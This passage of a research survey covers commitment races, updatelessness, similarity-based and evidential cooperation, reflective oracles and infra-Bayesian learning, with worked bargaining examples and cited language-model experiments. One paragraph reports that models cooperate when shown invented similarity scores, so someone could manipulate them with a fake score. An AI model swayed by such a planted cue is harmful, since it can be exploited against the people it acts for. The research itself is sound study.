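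The protocol works only if players can't easily commit somewhere else. Even then, Bob might hold out to build a reputation for ruthlessness in future deals. The protocol also deliberately leaves in place a race to register first. Alice got 20 units more than Bob by registering a second earlier, so both still have a reason to register a demand before thinking about it.

### Thinking as a move

The agents described so far learn about each other's commitments by observing them. Agents can also learn about them by thinking, which is harder to model as an ordinary game.

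As in the earlier example with Firm and Opportunist, suppose Alice believes Bob will give in to a firm demand with probability 80%, so immediately locking in a demand for 60 gets her 48 on average. If she could privately work out which kind of opponent Bob is, she would demand 60 if he gives in and 40 if he doesn't, for an average of 56, which is 8 more than from locking in 60. But if Bob can predict that she will work this out and then yield to a firm opponent, he will be firm, and she will get 40, which is 8 less than her average from locking in 60.

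Standard theory allows for ignorance to be an advantage. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (Wittbrodt, 2025) models a bargainer who loses track of time and so doesn't know how close the deadline is. This bargainer may rationally reject an ultimatum, which leads the other side to make fair offers near the deadline.

Standard theory can also treat thinking as a move. *Deliberation in Equilibrium* (Larson and Sandholm, 2000) models two agents that each have a problem too hard to solve exactly and that may gain by combining the two problems. Until a deadline, each can spend computing time on its own problem, the other's problem or the joint one. They then decide whether to use the joint solution and how to divide its value. Each agent has statistics on how much each solution is likely to improve with more computing. The paper analyses the equilibria of this game, with computing as part of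 each agent's strategy.

However, an equilibrium of this kind describes agents that already know how best to divide their computing time, given what the other will do. Alice doesn't start with that knowledge. To see that thinking about Bob would leave her 8 units worse off, she has to work out how Bob would respond to an Alice who had thought about him. Working that out already involves thinking about Bob, and he may be able to predict that too. A modeller can draw a game whose first move is Alice's choice of whether to think, but Alice can't study that game without doing some of the thinking she is deciding whether to do.

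The ordinary model still describes the race from outside, but Alice can't use it to decide how to deliberate. Her deliberation is an event in the world that Bob can respond to, so she is in Emmy's position rather than Alexei's.

### Updatelessness

Perhaps Alice could think as much as she likes without letting what she learns weaken her position, if she were updateless. An updateless agent sticks to the policy that looked best before it learned certain facts, even after it learns them.

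In the standard example, someone who can reliably predict your choices tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for $100. If it lands tails, they give you $1,000, but only if you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth (−100 + 1,000)/2 = $450 on average. Once you see heads, paying only costs you money, so an agent that updates on the result refuses. An updateless agent pays, because paying was part of the best policy before the toss.

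Kokotajlo writes that going updateless is "like making a bunch of commitments all at once". In the demand game, an updateless Alice might decide to demand 60 based on her initial 80% estimate, and keep demanding it even after she reads that Bob has submitted Firm. If Bob had known this in time, he would have had no reason to submit Firm. But if Bob is also updateless and started with the same estimate, they both demand 60 and get nothing.

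Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that updatelessness moves the difficulty into the agent's prior, the beliefs from which it chooses its policy. The agent has to decide when to fix that prior. If it fixes it after three seconds of thought, it may stay bound to a policy that a minute's thought would have ruled out, but waiting may teach it something that weakens its bargaining position.

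Soto argues that an agent that learns everything first and then decides which facts to ignore faces the same problem again. If that decision depends on the facts, opponents can exploit the dependence, and if it doesn't, the agent isn't using the facts at all.

It is also unclear which kind of agent would do better over time. An updateless agent relies heavily on its prior being right and may end up in a ruinous conflict, while an agent that always updates avoids such conflicts but may gradually lose its resources to opponents who exploit it. Soto thinks it is less likely than not that most superintelligent systems would coordinate easily without falling into commitment races. They would know far more game theory than we do, but their opponents would be harder to predict for the same reason.

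### Can capable agents avoid the race?

The decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. Suppose someone demands $6 out of $10 and you consider $5 fair. Yudkowsky would have you accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the other side expects slightly less than $5 and gains nothing by demanding more.

This policy is easy to write as a program for the demand game. The program demands 50 by default. Against a program that always demands 60, such as Firm, it demands 40 with probability 80% and 60 otherwise. Firm then gets 48 on average, so a designer who knows about the policy does better by demanding 50. In a similar proposal for Chicken, each program first looks for a plan that meets both programs' standards of fairness, such as tossing a coin to decide who swerves. If they can't agree on one, each goes straight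 often enough that the other would have done better to cooperate.

These policies deter only opponents who take them into account. Against a Firm that is already locked in, the program gets 0.8 × 40 = 32 on average, when it could have had 40 by yielding. The race gives designers a reason to lock in Firm before they have considered how anyone will respond. The programs also have to agree on what is fair. If Bob thinks 60/40 in his favour is fair, he can use the same method to punish Alice for demanding 50, and Soto sees no reason to expect most superintelligent systems to agree on fairness.

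Kokotajlo accepts that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle all this well, but worries that AI systems will make their commitments before they are wise enough to do so. Yudkowsky agrees that there is a basic structural problem here with no known solution and says the policy was meant to show what a solution should look like.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that agents don't have to hurry. On this view, an agent's main deadline is the moment it reads the other's commitment. It can postpone that moment by not simulating the other agent until it has committed, so it can think for as long as it needs.

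Two agents that commit in this way may still make incompatible demands, so the post proposes graded punishments. Suppose two agents share a pie and each commits to taking 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If each ends up with x, then x = 49 − 0.5(51 − x), so x = 47, and the clash destroys only 6% of the pie. Without the extra punishment, an agent that demanded 70% would still end up with 49%, so it would risk nothing by being greedy. Larger clashes destroy more. Under the same rule, two agents that each commit to 60% end up with 20% each, which means 60% of the pie is lost.

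A few days later, an update to the post described a possibly fatal flaw. Alice could add an exception to her commitment: she will yield to any opponent who locked in an extreme demand before knowing that she would make this exception. This avoids a clash with such opponents without encouraging anyone to become one, because the exception doesn't apply to anyone who knew about it when they committed. But if all sensible agents add this exception, locking in an extreme demand in ignorance becomes advantageous again, and the race may restart. The post also notes that an agent may find it hard to choose a commitment without imagining its opponent accurately enough to be influenced by that opponent.

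Alice may have another reason to keep thinking if her opponent reasons much as she does. If she cuts her deliberation short to commit first, her opponent will probably do the same, and she won't get ahead. Whether this should change her mind depends on whether she can treat her own choice as evidence about her opponent's.

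## When one agent's choice is evidence about the other's

Suppose Alice and Bob are copies of the same AI model, and each is deciding whether to cut its thinking short to lock in a demand of 60 first. In the earlier example of such a race, rushing was better whatever the other side did, although both sides lost when both rushed. That comparison changes Alice's choice while holding Bob's fixed. The program game also holds the other player's choice fixed, because its third premise is that the players choose independently. The theorem on renegotiation programs relies on the same premise. But if the same reasoning produces both choices, Alice has little reason to expect Bob to take his time while she rushes.

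### Playing against a near-copy

Philosophers call this problem the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself. The copies run separately, and neither can observe or affect the other's choice.

Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects. Alice's choice has no effect on Bob's, so she treats his as fixed and defects. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that an agent would most like to learn it had taken. If Alice learned that she had cooperated, she could infer that Bob had too, so under this theory she cooperates, as Rapoport recommended.

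Causal theorists object that Alice's cooperation is only a sign that Bob is cooperating, and that if he is, she could have had 5 instead of 3 by defecting. Evidential theorists reply that no copy ever gets the 5, because whatever leads Alice to defect also leads Bob to defect. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, doubt that they can settle which side is right about ideal agents, and are more interested in how language models decide. They cite Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tend to view evidential reasoning more favourably.

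Exact copies are rare, so it matters how much similarity the evidential argument requires. Suppose Bob makes the same choice as Alice with probability p and otherwise defects. Alice expects 3p if she cooperates and gets 1 if she defects, since Bob then defects either way, so cooperating is better when p is above 1/3. This threshold depends on what Bob does when he isn't mirroring her. If he otherwise cooperates, Alice gets 3 by cooperating and expects 5(1 − p) + p = 5 − 4p by defecting, so p has to be above 1/2.

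Avoiding the race to commit requires much less similarity. Suppose Bob matches Alice's choice of how long to think with probability p and otherwise rushes. In that example, rushing against an opponent who also rushes earned 40.5 and taking the full time earned 40.2, so Alice risks only 0.3 by taking her time. If Bob takes his time too, she gets 45.1. Even if p is only 10%, she does better on average by taking her time, though a causal decision theorist would still rush.

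### Similar agents dividing 100 units

In the demand game, suppose Bob mirrors Alice with probability p and otherwise demands 60. If Alice demands 60, she gets nothing either way. Demanding 50 gets her 50p on average, and demanding 40 always gets her 40. So demanding 50 is better than demanding 40 only when p is above 0.8. The threshold is high because, compared with demanding 40, demanding 50 gets her only 10 units more if Bob mirrors her and 40 units less if he doesn't.

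Kundu and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into a solution concept for symmetric games, in which the players have the same options and payoffs. Both players start from the same strategy s, which may involve randomising. A player who considers switching to another strategy s′ expects the other to make the same switch with probability b and to stay with s otherwise. The pair (s, s) is a b-similarity equilibrium if no switch pays, which means that for every s′,

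u(s, s) ≥ b · u(s′, s′) + (1 − b) · u(s′, s),

where u(x, y) is the payoff from playing x against y. When b is 0, this is the condition for a Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, the players are exact copies and must play whichever shared strategy pays them most.

In the demand game, two demands of 50 satisfy the condition for every value of b, and exact copies have no other equilibrium. Kundu and colleagues also prove that in a two-player game, an equilibrium payoff falls short of the best shared payoff by at most R(1 − b), where R is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. In the demand game R is 60, so if b is 0.9, each player gets at least 50 − 6 = 44. Strong similarity can therefore single out the even split from the many outcomes that the folk theorem allows, which reading code could not do.

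This works because the players' positions are the same. Consider again the two parties for whom the Nash solution was 50/50 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution about 67/33, and suppose both run the same model. If the first insists on the solution that favours it, this suggests the second is doing the same, and their demands clash. If the first concedes, this suggests the second is conceding too. They then demand 50 and 33, which leaves 17 units unclaimed.

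To divide everything, they have to pick the same solution, so one insists and the other concedes. The first party's choice of the Nash solution is evidence that the second will also choose it if their model prefers that solution on principle, because the model would then choose it in both positions. It is not evidence if the model picks whichever solution suits the position it is in. Neither party can tell which kind of model it is just from knowing that the other runs the same one. Two updateless copies could avoid the problem by following the rule they would have chosen before learning their positions, but only if they agree on which facts to ignore.

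### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans and colleagues developed the most detailed theory of agents that treat their own choices as evidence. Their decoupled agents, like AIXI, assign weights to environments and update them only when a new percept arrives.

An embedded Bayesian agent instead gives weights to universes, which include its own policy, so its actions can change the weights too. Write h for the history so far, a for an action, e for a percept, λ for a universe and w for its weight. When the agent takes action a, or considers taking it, the weight of each universe becomes

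w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h),

where ρ(a | h) is the probability that the agent itself gave to taking that action. Universes in which the action was likely gain weight. The agent then predicts its next percept with the new weights:

ρ(e | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) · λ(e | h, a), summed over all universes λ.

An embedded best response is the policy with the highest expected reward under these predictions. A causal decision theorist would use the same universes but would not reweight them when considering an action.

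For example, suppose Alice thinks two universes are equally likely. In one, she and Bob each cooperate with probability 90%, and in the other, each does so with probability 10%. Within each universe, their choices are independent. Conditional on Alice cooperating, the probability of the first universe rises to 90%, and the probability that Bob cooperates is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Conditional on her defecting, the probability that Bob cooperates is 18%. She expects 2.46 from cooperating and 1.72 from defecting, so she cooperates. A causal decision theorist would put the probability that Bob cooperates at 50% in both cases, expect 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, and defect.

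Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's only because she doesn't know which universe she is in. In the first universe, Bob cooperates with probability 90% whatever she does, so if she knew she was there, she would expect 4.6 from defecting and 2.7 from cooperating. Similarly, if Alice reads Bob's program and can work out what it will do, her choice is no longer evidence about his. Learning more about him can therefore remove her reason to cooperate, unless his program responds to hers.

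Meulemans and colleagues measure how strongly an agent's beliefs link its own behaviour to the rest of the world. If universe λ consists of policy π and environment ν, its degree of functional similarity is

log [w(λ) / (w(π) · w(ν))],

which is positive if the agent thinks this policy and this environment are more likely to occur together than they would be by chance. If the degree is zero for every universe, an agent that plays an embedded best response behaves exactly like a decoupled agent.

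Agents may resemble each other because they share an origin, such as the same base model, or because they found the same solution to a similar problem. Meulemans and colleagues argue that Occam's razor also favours such resemblance, since a universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs. They prove that the average degree of functional similarity is always positive under a prior that weights universes by simplicity, as AIXI's prior does for environments. But the theorem doesn't show that the average is large enough to matter, for example by exceeding a threshold like the 0.8 in the demand game.

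### What these agents learn to do

A Nash equilibrium cannot describe the long-run behaviour of these agents, because it compares a player's options while holding everyone else's behaviour fixed. Meulemans and colleagues propose two replacements. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. In the approximate version, the probabilities an agent assigns to possible courses of play may differ from the true ones by at most ε. In an embedded equilibrium, the counterpart of a Nash equilibrium, each policy must be optimal given how similar the agents really are, and all the agents must evaluate hypothetical changes of policy in the same way.

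Their main theorem concerns infinitely repeated games in which everyone sees all past actions. It assumes that each agent's prior gives some probability to how everyone really behaves. This grain-of-truth condition is hard to guarantee. If it holds, then for any ε above zero there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the agents play an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. Reaching an approximate embedded equilibrium requires further conditions. If the agents see only part of what happens, they converge to a weaker equilibrium in which their private histories may be correlated.

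In one of the paper's examples, two copies can learn to cooperate without knowing at first that they are copies. They play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly but care only about the current round, so they have no reason to cooperate to gain future rewards. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each agent initially gives probability α to the hypothesis that the other is its copy, and 1 − α to the hypothesis that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same prior. With these payoffs, an agent cooperates once it is more than 50% sure that it faces a copy.

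If α is below 50%, both agents begin by defecting. Copies always make the same move, and unrelated agents often don't, so each round in which their moves match makes it more likely that they are copies. After k rounds of mutual defection, the probability is

α / (α + (1 − α) · mₖ),

where mₖ is the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would defect k times in a row. To put numbers on this, let α be 10%, and suppose one policy in twenty always defects while the rest are as unpredictable as coin tosses. The probability that the agents are copies is then about 40% after three rounds and just over 50% after four. They cooperate from the fifth round on. If α were below about 4.8%, they would defect forever, because the other agent might simply be one of the policies that always defect.

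However, the theorem doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In a repeated demand game, suppose Alice and Bob care only about the current round and each always demands 40. Each believes that demanding more would indicate that the other was demanding 60. Since neither ever demands more, nothing contradicts this belief, and they waste 20 units in every round. Their behaviour meets both conditions for a subjective embedded equilibrium. A decoupled agent that had learned to expect a demand of 40 would demand 60. Treating choices as evidence can therefore support wasteful deals as well as cooperation, depending on what the agents believe about choices they never make.

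Agents can't plan over an unlimited future in practice, so Meulemans and colleagues also study agents that plan a few steps ahead and rely on predictions of their own behaviour after that. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) builds a small agent along these lines for a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. A recurrent neural network learns to predict the next entry in a record of past play, and a planning procedure uses these predictions to improve the agent's policy. The network trains from scratch on recorded play in each of 30 phases.

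*A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, August 2026) applied the theory to agents powered by foundation models, the large pretrained models behind systems such as chatbots. Classical game theory predicts mutual defection in simple social dilemmas, but these agents consistently converged to stable cooperation when they planned optimally. The paper explains that an agent infers whether its partner behaves similarly, and then treats its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the partner will cooperate too.

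According to Kundu and colleagues, these agents could judge similarity from their full history with each other or from how each had played against the same third parties. Such a history also lets an agent build a detailed model of its partner, so it is hard to tell how much of the cooperation came from similarity alone. Kundu and colleagues avoided this problem in their own experiments by giving each agent only a similarity score.

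The agents in this theory are embedded only in a limited sense, because their actions and percepts still pass through fixed channels. In the repeated games, a universe is just a list of policies, one for each player. The theory therefore doesn't cover someone reading an agent's memory outside the fixed channels, or editing its code.

### Similarity in ordinary games

A Cartesian agent can make the same choices as an embedded one. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that one could give it a single hypothesis, an environment that responds to each action according to the embedded agent's predictions ρ(e | h, a). But the Cartesian agent would be certain about its environment, and it would treat Alice's cooperation as a cause of Bob's. Someone would also have to use the embedded model to work out the predictions beforehand. The two agents would start to behave differently if they explored to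 reduce their uncertainty, since the Cartesian agent would have none.

Ordinary game theory already allows players' choices to be correlated. In a correlated equilibrium, each player receives a private signal, and the signals may be related. But a player considering whether to ignore its signal assumes the others will still follow theirs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is then better whatever the signal, so correlation alone does not produce cooperation.

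A more promising approach is to let the players observe how similar they are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies players who submit policies and receive a signal of how different those policies are. A typical policy cooperates if the difference is below some threshold and defects otherwise. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that full access to another agent's code or weights is often unrealistic, whereas partial transparency is common.

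For example, suppose a noisy test reports "similar" 90% of the time when two policies are identical and 20% of the time when they differ. Both players see the result. If both submit a policy that cooperates only when the result is "similar", each expects 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. A player who switches to always defecting expects 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. The two cooperative policies are therefore in equilibrium. Neither player needs evidential reasoning, because switching policies changes the chance of a "similar" result and so changes how likely the other policy is to cooperate.

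The model thus explains how similar agents can cooperate when a signal depends on what they submit. It cannot explain cooperation between two copies in separate rooms that receive no signal. It also assumes that the designers choose their policies independently, so even if the same reasoning leads both to submit a policy that always defects, each can consider changing only their own.

In *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013), Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass replace the signal with the possibility that players detect each other's changes of mind. A player may believe that if they switch strategies, the others might notice and change theirs. Standard game theory treats players as opaque, meaning that nobody reacts to a switch. In *Translucent Players* (2016), Capraro and Halpern give the example of someone who decides to defect and whose partner senses their guilt. They show that translucency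 can account for many regularities in how people behave in social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Suppose two players both intend to cooperate, and each believes that if they switched to defecting, the other would notice with probability q and defect too. Switching is then worth 5(1 − q) + q = 5 − 4q, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation when q is above 1/2. The calculation is the same as for a near-copy that otherwise cooperates, but here one player's switch would cause the other's, so a causal decision theorist can accept it.

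In bargaining, however, translucency can reward aggressive demands that similarity discourages. Suppose both players intend to demand 50 and Alice considers demanding 60. If Bob is similar to her and makes the same switch, they both get nothing. If he instead notices her switch in time and gives his best reply, he demands 40 and she gets 60. If he doesn't notice, he still demands 50 and they both get nothing, so switching raises her expected payoff only if he notices with a probability above 5/6. An ordinary game can represent either case, but only if the modeller already knows why Bob's demand would change.

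### Telling language models how similar they are

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent language models consistently defect in social dilemmas played only once. Kundu and colleagues tested whether information about similarity would change this. They told each model that the other agent's decision-making was some percentage similar to its own, from 0% to 100%, and asked it to maximise its own points in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation paid 2, mutual defection 1, lone defection 3 and lone cooperation 0. With these payoffs, cooperating earns more points on average if the other agent mirrors the choice with probability above 1/2 and otherwise chooses independently.

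Six of the nine models, including Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation between 60% and 80% similarity. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when similarity was 80%, and it never cooperated at higher levels. The older GPT-4o chose fairly randomly at all levels.

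In their written reasoning, many models treated the percentage as the probability that the other agent would make the same choice, and some derived the 50% threshold themselves. They seldom appealed to the good of both players. GPT-5.4 mini reasoned that defecting was better whatever the other agent did, and that an agent that thought the same way would also defect. Two models that reason this way do both defect, which illustrates that similarity alone does not make agents cooperate. They must also treat their own choice as evidence about the other's before they settle on it.

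Changes to the payoffs support this interpretation. Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit of cooperation so that the theoretical threshold fell to 20% or 10%. Three of the five models they retested then almost always cooperated once similarity reached 10% to 30%. With more reasoning, Gemini also came closer to the theory, switching sharply from defecting to cooperating at about 50% similarity.

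Other changes affected the models' choices when they should not have. When the researchers described the same scores as percentages of difference instead of similarity, Claude always defected, and Gemma 4 31B cooperated only when told that the difference was 0%. The researchers also told models that a score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which are no evidence of how either agent decides. Of the five models, only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised these scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Models may therefore cooperate partly because a score sounds high, whatever it measures, and someone could exploit this by inventing a score.

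Kundu and colleagues then computed real scores from how often pairs of models gave the same answers on existing tests. With scores based on moral dilemmas or personality questions, the models mostly cooperated and achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation. Scores based on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, were much lower, and the models almost always defected. But when models read each other's answers and explanations from that test and judged the similarity themselves, they gave high scores and cooperated much more. Explanations may sound alike even when the agents behave differently, so an agent that reads another's reasoning may overestimate how similar they are.

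All the games in these experiments were symmetric. The closest to bargaining was Chicken, in which each player gains 1 if only the other swerves, loses 1 if only they swerve, and loses 10 in a crash. Without similarity, players in the symmetric equilibrium go straight 10% of the time. Under Kundu and colleagues' theory, this falls to about 3% at a similarity of 50%, and to zero for exact copies. Most models swerved about 90% of the time when the researchers didn't mention similarity, and nearly always when they did. At 0% similarity, however, Gemma always went straight. Some models reasoned that an agent completely different from them would not make the same choice, so they could go straight without risking a crash.

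## Learning to predict a bargainer as complex as oneself

In the earlier example with Firm and Opportunist, each designer misjudged the other's program and both got nothing. They could learn from repeated bargaining only if the program game's fourth premise held, that each player's beliefs include what the other really does. This is because under Bayes' rule, a possibility that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever happens.

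Suppose Alice and Bob play the demand game many times, starting from the same beliefs. Each assumes that the other picks demands at random in fixed proportions, estimates those proportions from past rounds, and makes the demand with the highest expected payoff. Both start out expecting the other to demand 40, so both demand 60 and get nothing. After enough clashes both switch to 40, and after enough rounds at 40 both try 60 again. In the long run they clash in one round out of three and both demand 40 in the other two. Each estimates the other's proportions correctly but doesn't consider that the other might be learning too, and they average about 27 units a round, when always demanding 40 would have earned each of them 40.

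### The grain-of-truth problem

In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave a condition under which this kind of learning succeeds. In their infinitely repeated games, each player has a prior over the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule and plays a best response. If every player's prior gives some probability to the strategies the others actually use (a "grain of truth"), play converges to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies.

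The hard part is finding a set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same set. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give a small example for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy in the set cooperates until a particular round or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. The best response to an opponent from this set is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely to defect soon, and then defect first. This response is also in the set. But if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best responses fall outside the set.

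A Bayesian agent must work with all its hypotheses at once, so it is normally more complex than any of them. Vanessa Kosoy explained in an AXRP interview that a powerful agent can include a weaker one among its hypotheses, but two agents usually can't each include the other.

Predicting an agent as complex as oneself remains difficult even with its source code and unlimited computing power. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates this with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that have each other's source code and predict each other perfectly. If the first plays heads, the second plays tails, but then the first should have predicted this and played tails. Every pair of moves leads to the same contradiction,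 so the players can't both predict perfectly and respond optimally.

### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

Fallenstein and colleagues get around this problem with a reflective oracle. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions an ordinary program may be unable to answer. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does machine M output 1 with probability greater than p?", where M may itself consult the same oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

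The oracle avoids contradictions by randomising. Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether the machine will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, the only case in which the oracle may answer at random.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Let u₁ and u₀ be their expected payoffs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

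½ + (u₁ − u₀)/2

and asks whether this is above one half. If the answer is yes, it takes the first action; otherwise, it takes the second. It never has to run the other agent's program, so two agents can make their choices this way without simulating each other forever.

In the demand game, suppose the players can demand only 40 or 60. If Bob demands 40 with probability q, Alice expects 60q from demanding 60 and gets 40 from demanding 40, so the oracle may randomise its answer to her only if q is 2/3. It can answer both players consistently in three ways, which are the Nash equilibria of this reduced game: Alice demands 60 and Bob 40, Alice demands 40 and Bob 60, or each demands 40 with probability 2/3. Fallenstein and colleagues prove in general that the oracle answers the players' questions consistently exactly when their strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium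 has an oracle that produces it.

The result matters for the choice between Cartesian and embedded models because these players are part of the world they reason about. Each treats its opponents as an ordinary part of the environment, yet they still play as standard game theory predicts. But the agents use causal decision theory, so two copies would still defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### What agents with a shared oracle can learn

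Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to build a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to a very wide range of priors over the set itself. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that a Bayesian agent that uses this set as its hypotheses has a grain of truth even if its environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power. AIXI's hypotheses, by contrast, do not include a world that contains a second AIXI.

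A grain of truth is not always enough if the players also have to learn the rules of the game. A Bayesian agent that suspects an action of doing permanent damage may never try it, and so never learn whether it is safe. Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, which explores more. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. If all the agents do this, they converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium in any computable game, even if they didn't know its rules at the start.

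No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is limit-computable, meaning an algorithm can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's behaviour. However, nobody can tell at any stage how close the current guess is.

The 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerned purely Bayesian players. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) supplies the missing proof. It constructs one strategy that gives some weight to every strategy in the set, and each player uses it as a prior for what the others will do. In any computable, infinitely repeated game with known rules, such players eventually play almost as they would in an ε-Nash equilibrium. The players don't need to know that their opponents are Bayesian.

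In repeated Matching Pennies, for instance, players who care almost only about the current round end up choosing heads about half the time. A Bayesian agent never needs to randomise, and these players do so only because the two choices become exactly tied and the oracle breaks the tie at random.

Earlier impossibility theorems had suggested that no rich set of strategies could have these properties. The economist John Nachbar proved that, in a broad class of repeated games, no set can meet four plausible conditions at once. One of them is that for each randomising strategy in the set, the set also contains a deterministic strategy that makes only moves the randomising one makes with more than some minimum probability. Wyeth and colleagues' set violates this condition, so the theorem does not apply to it.

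Wyeth and colleagues also use their oracles to give an agent consistent beliefs about its own future actions. Meulemans and colleagues' convergence theorem for embedded agents needs a grain of truth too, so they define a related oracle and prove that it exists. This oracle lets an agent consider universes that contain other agents making predictions with the same oracle.

### The cost of sharing an oracle

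These results assume that all the players consult the same oracle, but there are many possible oracles. In the demand game, suppose that under Alice's oracle she demands 60 and Bob demands 40, while under Bob's oracle he demands 60 and she demands 40. Both then demand 60 and get nothing. To agree on an oracle, they would have to solve the original bargaining problem of who gets the 60.

Kosoy considers the approach very fragile because someone has to synchronise the agents in advance. Wyeth and colleagues accept that the assumption is hard to justify for players in general. They speculate that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

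Sharing an oracle doesn't guarantee a good deal either. The folk theorem for repeated games implies that a repeated demand game has wasteful equilibria as well as efficient ones, and the convergence theorems don't show that the agents will reach an efficient one.

Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, proposed a bargaining procedure that does. In *Cooperative Oracles*, each player has a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited. (A player may be happy to exploit others.) The procedure picks an outcome that is Pareto-efficient among those in everyone's fair set.

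For this to work, a player must have some fair response to anything the others might do. Mixtures of fair responses must also be fair, and the fair responses must not change abruptly when the others change their behaviour slightly. Garrabrant shows that the fair sets then always overlap. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, as does the proof that reflective oracles exist.

In the demand game, suppose each player considers an outcome fair if the other player doesn't get more on average. The outcomes both consider fair are those with equal average payoffs, and the best of these is a 50/50 split.

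If each player thinks 60/40 in their own favour is fair, the result depends on how they treat lower payoffs. Suppose each refuses to let the other have more than two thirds of what they get themselves. Then the only outcome in both fair sets gives them both nothing. If we apply the milder rule from Garrabrant's Prisoner's Dilemma example, Alice lets Bob have up to 40 if she gets 60, and lowers this limit by 0.1 for every unit she falls short. If Bob does the same and each ends up with x, then x = 40 − 0.1(60 − x), so each gets about 37.8. This is slightly less than they could have guaranteed themselves, but neither gains by having a greedy idea of fairness. Garrabrant describes the procedure as a formal version of Yudkowsky's proposal for dealing with agents who disagree about what is fair.

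The procedure still leaves some disputes open. If one player in a Prisoner's Dilemma always cooperates and considers that fair, any amount of cooperation by the other is Pareto-efficient, and the procedure picks an outcome arbitrarily. The players would again need to agree on how to pick. They would also need to start with their ideas of fairness, since the procedure doesn't include learning.

### Infra-Bayesianism

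An agent may not need a complete and correct hypothesis about its opponent. Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents in a world too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. A Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution over what might happen. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of distributions, which leaves open which of them is right. The agent has a prior over hypotheses as usual, but judges a policy by its worst expected payoff within each set. It picks the policy π that maximises

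Σ ζ(h) · min E_μ[u | π], summed over all hypotheses h,

where ζ(h) is the prior probability of h, E_μ[u | π] is the expected payoff of π under the distribution μ, and the minimum is over all distributions μ in h.

For example, suppose Alice's only hypothesis is that Bob demands 40 with a probability between 50% and 90% and otherwise demands 60. Demanding 60 would earn her only 30 on average in the worst case, so she demands 40. If the range were 70% to 90%, demanding 60 would earn her 42 on average in the worst case, so she would demand 60.

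A hypothesis can also cover one aspect of the world and leave the rest open. Kosoy's example is an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is zero. An agent can learn and use this pattern even if no computer could predict the other bits. Similarly, Alice might learn that Bob always demands 50 after she has demanded 50, even if he is as complex as she is and she has no idea how he behaves otherwise.

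The theory of how such agents learn is still incomplete. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves limits on how much an agent loses while learning which of several options to choose, when it knows only a set of distributions for each option's results. The paper leaves extending this to reinforcement learning, where actions have lasting consequences, for later work. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares infra-Bayesian and classical learners.

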